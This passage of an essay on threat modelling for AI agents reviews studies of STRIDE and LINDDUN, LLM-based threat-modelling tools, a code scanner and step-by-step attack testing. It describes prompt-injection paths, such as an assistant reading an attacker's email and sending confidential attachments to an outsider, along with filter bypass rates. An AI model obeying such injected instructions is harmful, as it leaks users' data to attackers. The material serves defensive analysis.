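Only the difference on leaves was statistically significant. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that the method is highly effective for both groups, but these scores are better evidence that it is similarly effective for both. The weak result on leaves matters because leaves are the steps an analyst rates.

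The students did better at drawing. The researchers described an existing tree in writing and asked the students to rebuild the tree from the description. Of 89 attempts, 57 (64%) matched the original on all seven counts, such as the number of attack steps and of AND nodes. However, the description already contained every step, so the task didn't test whether the students could think of attacks. The students also drew trees for scenarios of their own choice, and the researchers judged about two-thirds of these largely complete. But a student could pick a scenario they already understood, which a developer with a new agent can't do.

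An earlier study by Lallie and colleagues found that computer scientists did clearly better with similar diagrams. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suspect that the labels explain the difference, because some of the earlier labels looked like "sshd_bof(1,2)", while theirs avoided technical terms. If they are right, the owner of the booking business could check a leaf labeled "have the assistant email the records to the customer", but probably not one labeled "exfiltration via agent tool invocation".

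### How many threats analysts miss

Someone who can draw a correct attack tree may still leave out most of the attacks. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many threats analysts find with STRIDE. Their participants were 57 master's students in computer science, who worked in teams to analyze a system for publishing digital newspapers. The teams had three lectures, a four-hour supervised session and about ten days to finish at home. *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (Wuyts, 2015) describes a similar study of LINDDUN with 54 students and a system of smart meters, which report a household's use of electricity, gas and water.

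Both studies measured precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) and recall (the share of threats on a reference list that a team found).

| Method | System | Teams | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Newspaper system without security controls | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| STRIDE | Newspaper system with login and access controls | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| LINDDUN | Smart meters | 27 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

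Most of the threats the teams reported were correct, but the STRIDE teams missed about two-thirds of the threats and the LINDDUN teams missed nearly half. LINDDUN's higher recall doesn't show that it is the better method, because the teams analyzed different systems and a LINDDUN team had about 22 threats to find, while most STRIDE teams had about 60.

The STRIDE average is also higher than the typical team's result. One of the first ten teams found 53 of 55 threats, but the median team found only about a quarter. Teams that worked longer did not find more correct threats. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the students, especially for denial of service, where they missed the most.

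Even these figures may make the threat models look more reliable than they are. The STRIDE study counted a threat as missed only if it applied to the system and appeared in a published catalogue but not in the team's report. A team with a perfect score could therefore still have missed attacks that the catalogue didn't include. Catalogues for agents leave out more attacks, because they are new and still changing.

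Wuyts also asked the participants how well they had done, and 73% were convinced that they had found all the important threats, although they realised that they had missed some others. Wuyts concludes that they overestimated their performance, but 58% guessed that they had found between half and three-quarters of the threats, which is close to the actual average of 56%. Their confidence about the important threats is more worrying, and the study can't show whether it was justified, because recall counts trivial and serious threats equally.

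The 2026 study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues is newer and concerns an AI system, but it compared methods, not analysts, so it doesn't show how much a typical team would miss. The student studies are still the better guide to that, although teams may miss more than these studies suggest when they model agents.

### Whether analysts find the same threats

Even experienced privacy researchers can find different threats in the same system. Wuyts gave the smart-meter system to three who did not know LINDDUN. They worked separately for about a week and found 24 valid threats between them. All three researchers found three of these threats, and the totals imply that each of the other 21 was found by only one researcher. The most senior considered harms to society, another concentrated on the customer website and stored data, and the third concentrated on data passing to outside companies.

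Two people who knew LINDDUN well had found 22 threats in the same system, but they had missed 13 of the 24 that the three researchers found. Wuyts therefore calculates LINDDUN's reliability as 22 / (22 + 13), or 63%, well below her target of 80%. On the same measure, the three researchers together score 24 / 35, or 69%, because they missed 11 threats that the LINDDUN users found.

The overlap between the two lists gives a very rough estimate of how many threats both groups missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. The researchers found 11 of the 22 threats on the LINDDUN list, or half. If they also found half of all the threats in the system, their 24 threats imply a total of about 48, including 13 that neither group listed. The estimate is too low if both groups tended to find the same obvious threats, and too high if they looked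 in different places, as these groups partly did.

People agree much more about threats that somebody has already written down. In the STRIDE study, two experts separately marked 260 reported threats and disagreed on fewer than 4% of them. In the LINDDUN study, they disagreed on 4% of 275. These experts marked against a known catalogue, which made agreement easier, but the contrast still suggests that analysts differ mostly in which threats they think of, rather than in which they accept. Two people working on the booking assistant should therefore make separate lists before comparing them, because discussing the threats first could lead both to think of the same ones.

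All three privacy researchers had listed inference, which means working out new facts from data one already holds, but LINDDUN had missed it. After the study, Wuyts revised the method to cover inference and excessive data collection. This is a good reason to compare a method's results with those of independent experts from time to time.

### Language models as analysts

Checking hundreds of combinations of data flow and threat type by hand is tiring, so several groups have tried to automate the work. Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise (2024) built *PILLAR*, a web tool that uses language models to apply LINDDUN. The user writes a description of an application, and a model can draw the data flow diagram from that description or from a picture. The tool then offers three ways to look for threats.

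- A single prompt asks the model for threats of each LINDDUN type. Mollaeefar and colleagues say that the results are usually unspecific.
- The user picks a data flow and one or more threat types. The model looks for a threat at the source, in the flow and at the destination, using LINDDUN's threat trees.
- The tool simulates a team playing LINDDUN GO, a version of the method in which people draw cards that each describe a common privacy threat.

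In the simulated card game, the tool gives several copies of a model different roles, such as privacy expert or developer. Each copy decides whether the threat on the card applies and explains why. It then receives the whole team's answers and responds again, for as many rounds as the user chooses. Another copy acts as judge and gives the final verdict.

Mollaeefar and colleagues expect this debate to make the tool less likely to overlook serious risks. The debate could help the team apply a card correctly, but it can't add a threat that is not in the deck. Copies of one model may also miss the same threats. The tool can mix models from different companies, which might reduce that problem.

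The 2024 paper contains no case studies or evaluation results, although both are promised in its introduction, so it gives no precision or recall figures. Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise (2025) stress that the tool frees experts from repetitive tasks so that they can set the scope and complete the diagram. This aim is more realistic, since an expert who has set the scope is better able to notice a wrong threat.

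Tests of such tools often measure whether models agree, as Savaliya and colleagues did for part of PriMod4AI, but agreement is a poor measure of correctness. Suppose a system has 100 possible threats, of which 20 are real, and two models flag the same 60, including 15 of the real ones. The models agree perfectly, but only a quarter of the threats they flag are real, and both miss the other five.

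*PILLAR* is one of many such tools. Mollaeefar and colleagues mention another, STRIDE-GPT, which generates threat models and attack trees for an application, but they give no accuracy figures for it. The attack trees need a separate test because a model could list every correct step and still put an OR node where an AND node belongs, which would change the numbers calculated from the tree.

Some studies have compared language models' answers with a standard. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on classifying threats to 5G phone networks by STRIDE category. Models with extra training on telecommunications or security did not consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better, but not by enough to be reliable. The method used to pick each next word also affected whether a model gave a valid answer. Other models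 may classify threats better, but an analyst also has to find them.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) covers the related work of analysts who research what attackers are doing. It found that models could greatly reduce analysts' workload, but had trouble finding relevant reports without also flagging many irrelevant ones. They also had trouble matching attackers' behaviour to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. An analyst who used a model to find ATT&CK techniques for an attack tree would need to check each match.

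For now, a developer can reasonably merge a language model's list of threats with the lists that separate analysts produce. A false threat takes a few minutes to reject, and a real one that nobody else thought of may be very important. Replacing a person's list with the model's would be much riskier, because no one would then notice what the model had left out.

### A code scanner based on MAESTRO

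A threat model also becomes less accurate whenever somebody adds a tool to the agent or changes its instructions. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a scanner called TITO ("Threat In and Threat Out") that works from the program's code instead of a diagram. It searches the code for parts such as language model calls, tool lists and memory, assigns them to MAESTRO's layers, and traces how data passes between them.

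Leath and Huang ran the scanner on an agent that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. One was an exposed access key, which ordinary scanners also catch. Another was a path from the user's message through the model to the tools, with no permission check. The booking assistant has much the same weakness, and a program that points to the lines of code where a check belongs is useful.

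The scanner can run on each change a developer proposes, and can block the change if it finds a serious threat. Leath and Huang say that every agent with tools has critical findings. If so, blocking all critical findings would stop every such agent, and the rating can't distinguish dangerous agents from safer ones. The scanner's other mode is more practical because it reports only the threats that a change introduces. A developer who gave the booking assistant a new payment tool would see only the threats that tool added.

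Leath and Huang don't report how many of the nine threats were false alarms or how many real ones the scanner missed. Leath helped make the scanner and Huang helped make MAESTRO, so an independent test would be especially useful. Somebody could plant known weaknesses in several agents' code and count how many the scanner finds, then repair those weaknesses and run it again to count the false alarms.

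Even a perfect scan of the code would miss some threats. Leath and Huang say that the scanner concentrates on MAESTRO's first three layers, which leaves out deployment, monitoring, compliance and the agent's wider surroundings. The booking assistant's code also doesn't show that customers mention disabilities in their emails, or that they don't know a model reads those emails.

### Testing one step at a time

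Finding a threat doesn't establish how likely it is to succeed. MATRA's ratings are based on expert judgement, and the hospital's scores are based on flaws from other products. Schneider proposed in April 2026 that developers test selected steps of an attack tree and use the results to update the rest of it. He calls these tests "micro attack simulations".

The tester gets direct access to one control. For example, they can test a filter on incoming emails by sending it hundreds of malicious texts without getting each one through the mail server. Schneider suggests starting with controls that several attack paths share, or that are the only barrier on a path. He also includes controls that work only some of the time, such as a model that detects injected instructions.

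Schneider's example is an office assistant that reads an attacker's email and sends confidential attachments to an outsider. The attack has five steps, each with at least one control. Suppose tests show that the control meant to keep the assistant on its assigned task lets through 15% of attacks (a hypothetical figure). Suppose also that the screen where a person approves outgoing emails shows only the action, not what led to it. The remaining controls then look much weaker than they did on the diagram, and the path needs more work. The tree matters because the same failure would be less serious on a path with a strong control further along.

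He also suggests testing the weakest child of an AND node, because the whole path is blocked if it holds. But any child that holds blocks the path, so a developer with time for only one test would do better to start with the control they most expect to hold.

Two filters that each let 15% of attacks through would together let through about 2% if they failed independently, but 15% if the same attacks got past both. Schneider therefore recommends testing whether a second control catches what the first misses. If 15 of 100 test attacks get past the first filter and the second stops five of those, ten get past both. The developer can then use 10% in the attack tree without assuming anything about independence.

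The number of tests matters too. If 6 of 40 attacks get through, the measured rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. With 60 of 400, it narrows to between 12% and 19%. If none of 40 gets through, a true rate of 7% is still plausible. A program or model usually labels each attack a success or failure, and it can be wrong. If the true rate is 2%, mislabeling 5% of the blocked attacks as successes raises the measured rate to nearly 7%. Schneider recommends having a person check a sample of the labels.

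Schneider proposes labelling each step in the tree with the evidence for it: an untested assumption, a design review, a laboratory test, a test of the whole path, or repeated tests across versions. This is easy to do and would improve most of the trees described earlier, which don't distinguish guesses from measurements. Testing a step on its own can't show that an attacker could reach it, so he still recommends testing the whole path for the most serious risks.

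### What an attack rate says about a deployed agent

Tsafac Nkombong (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, used an adapted version of STRIDE to assess a chatbot in a sandbox and reports that defences cut the share of successful attacks from 80% to 15%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts at 15% each still has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, the same as for a single attempt before the defences.

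Real attempts aren't independent, which can also help the attacker. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it, and its success rate may be close to 100% until the developer notices. Schneider adds that an attacker with a capable AI model can try thousands of variations overnight. A filter that lets through 15% of a fixed set of attacks mostly just delays such an attacker, while rewording can't bypass a fixed list of approved email addresses.

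A benchmark rate is most useful for comparisons. If two models face the same attacks with the same tools, the one that resists more of them is probably the better choice for the booking assistant. The developer can also repeat a test after each update to see whether a defence has got worse. To predict incidents, the developer would need to know how often people attack this business, how closely those attacks resemble the test, and what a successful attack could reach. At a 15% success rate, one attempt a year means about 0.15 successes a year and 100 attempts mean about 15, but no test of the assistant can show how many attempts to expect.

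### Whether threat modelling reduces incidents

None of the studies above counted incidents. Scandariato and colleagues wrote that Microsoft had never published figures on STRIDE's effectiveness, although people often credited STRIDE with improving the company's products. They also cite a survey in which 35 of 51 well-known companies reviewed their designs for security risks. This shows that companies consider such reviews worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the reviews prevent attacks.

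The study of STRIDE offers some indirect evidence. In its third year, four teams wrote security requirements for logging in and for access to data, before and after the STRIDE analysis. Beforehand, every team assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring of suspicious logins. These requirements are better and probably make a system safer. But the teams also knew the system better by then, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking about security without STRIDE.

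A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. Researchers could assign some development teams to threat modelling and others to spend the same hours on another security activity, such as reviewing code, and then count serious incidents. If one agent in ten has a serious incident each year and threat modelling halves that rate, researchers would need about 430 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to look equally hard for incidents in both groups, because teams that model threats may add better logs and so discover more of the attacks against them.

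A smaller study could replace real incidents with staged ones. Outside testers would attack each agent without seeing its threat model, and the researchers would then check whether each successful attack was in the model and how the analysts had rated it. If paths rated High did not succeed more often than paths rated Low, the ratings would be little help in deciding what to fix first. MITRE's four OpenClaw cases already allow a very small test of whether a model includes the attacks that occur, and two of them fell outside MATRA's trees.

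The staged version would not measure how often real attackers try each path. To measure that, somebody has to compare dated threat models with later incidents across many similar agents. A single booking business will probably have too few incidents to learn from. A company that hosts thousands of assistants could make the comparison if it kept the original ratings and recorded the attacks that nobody had predicted.
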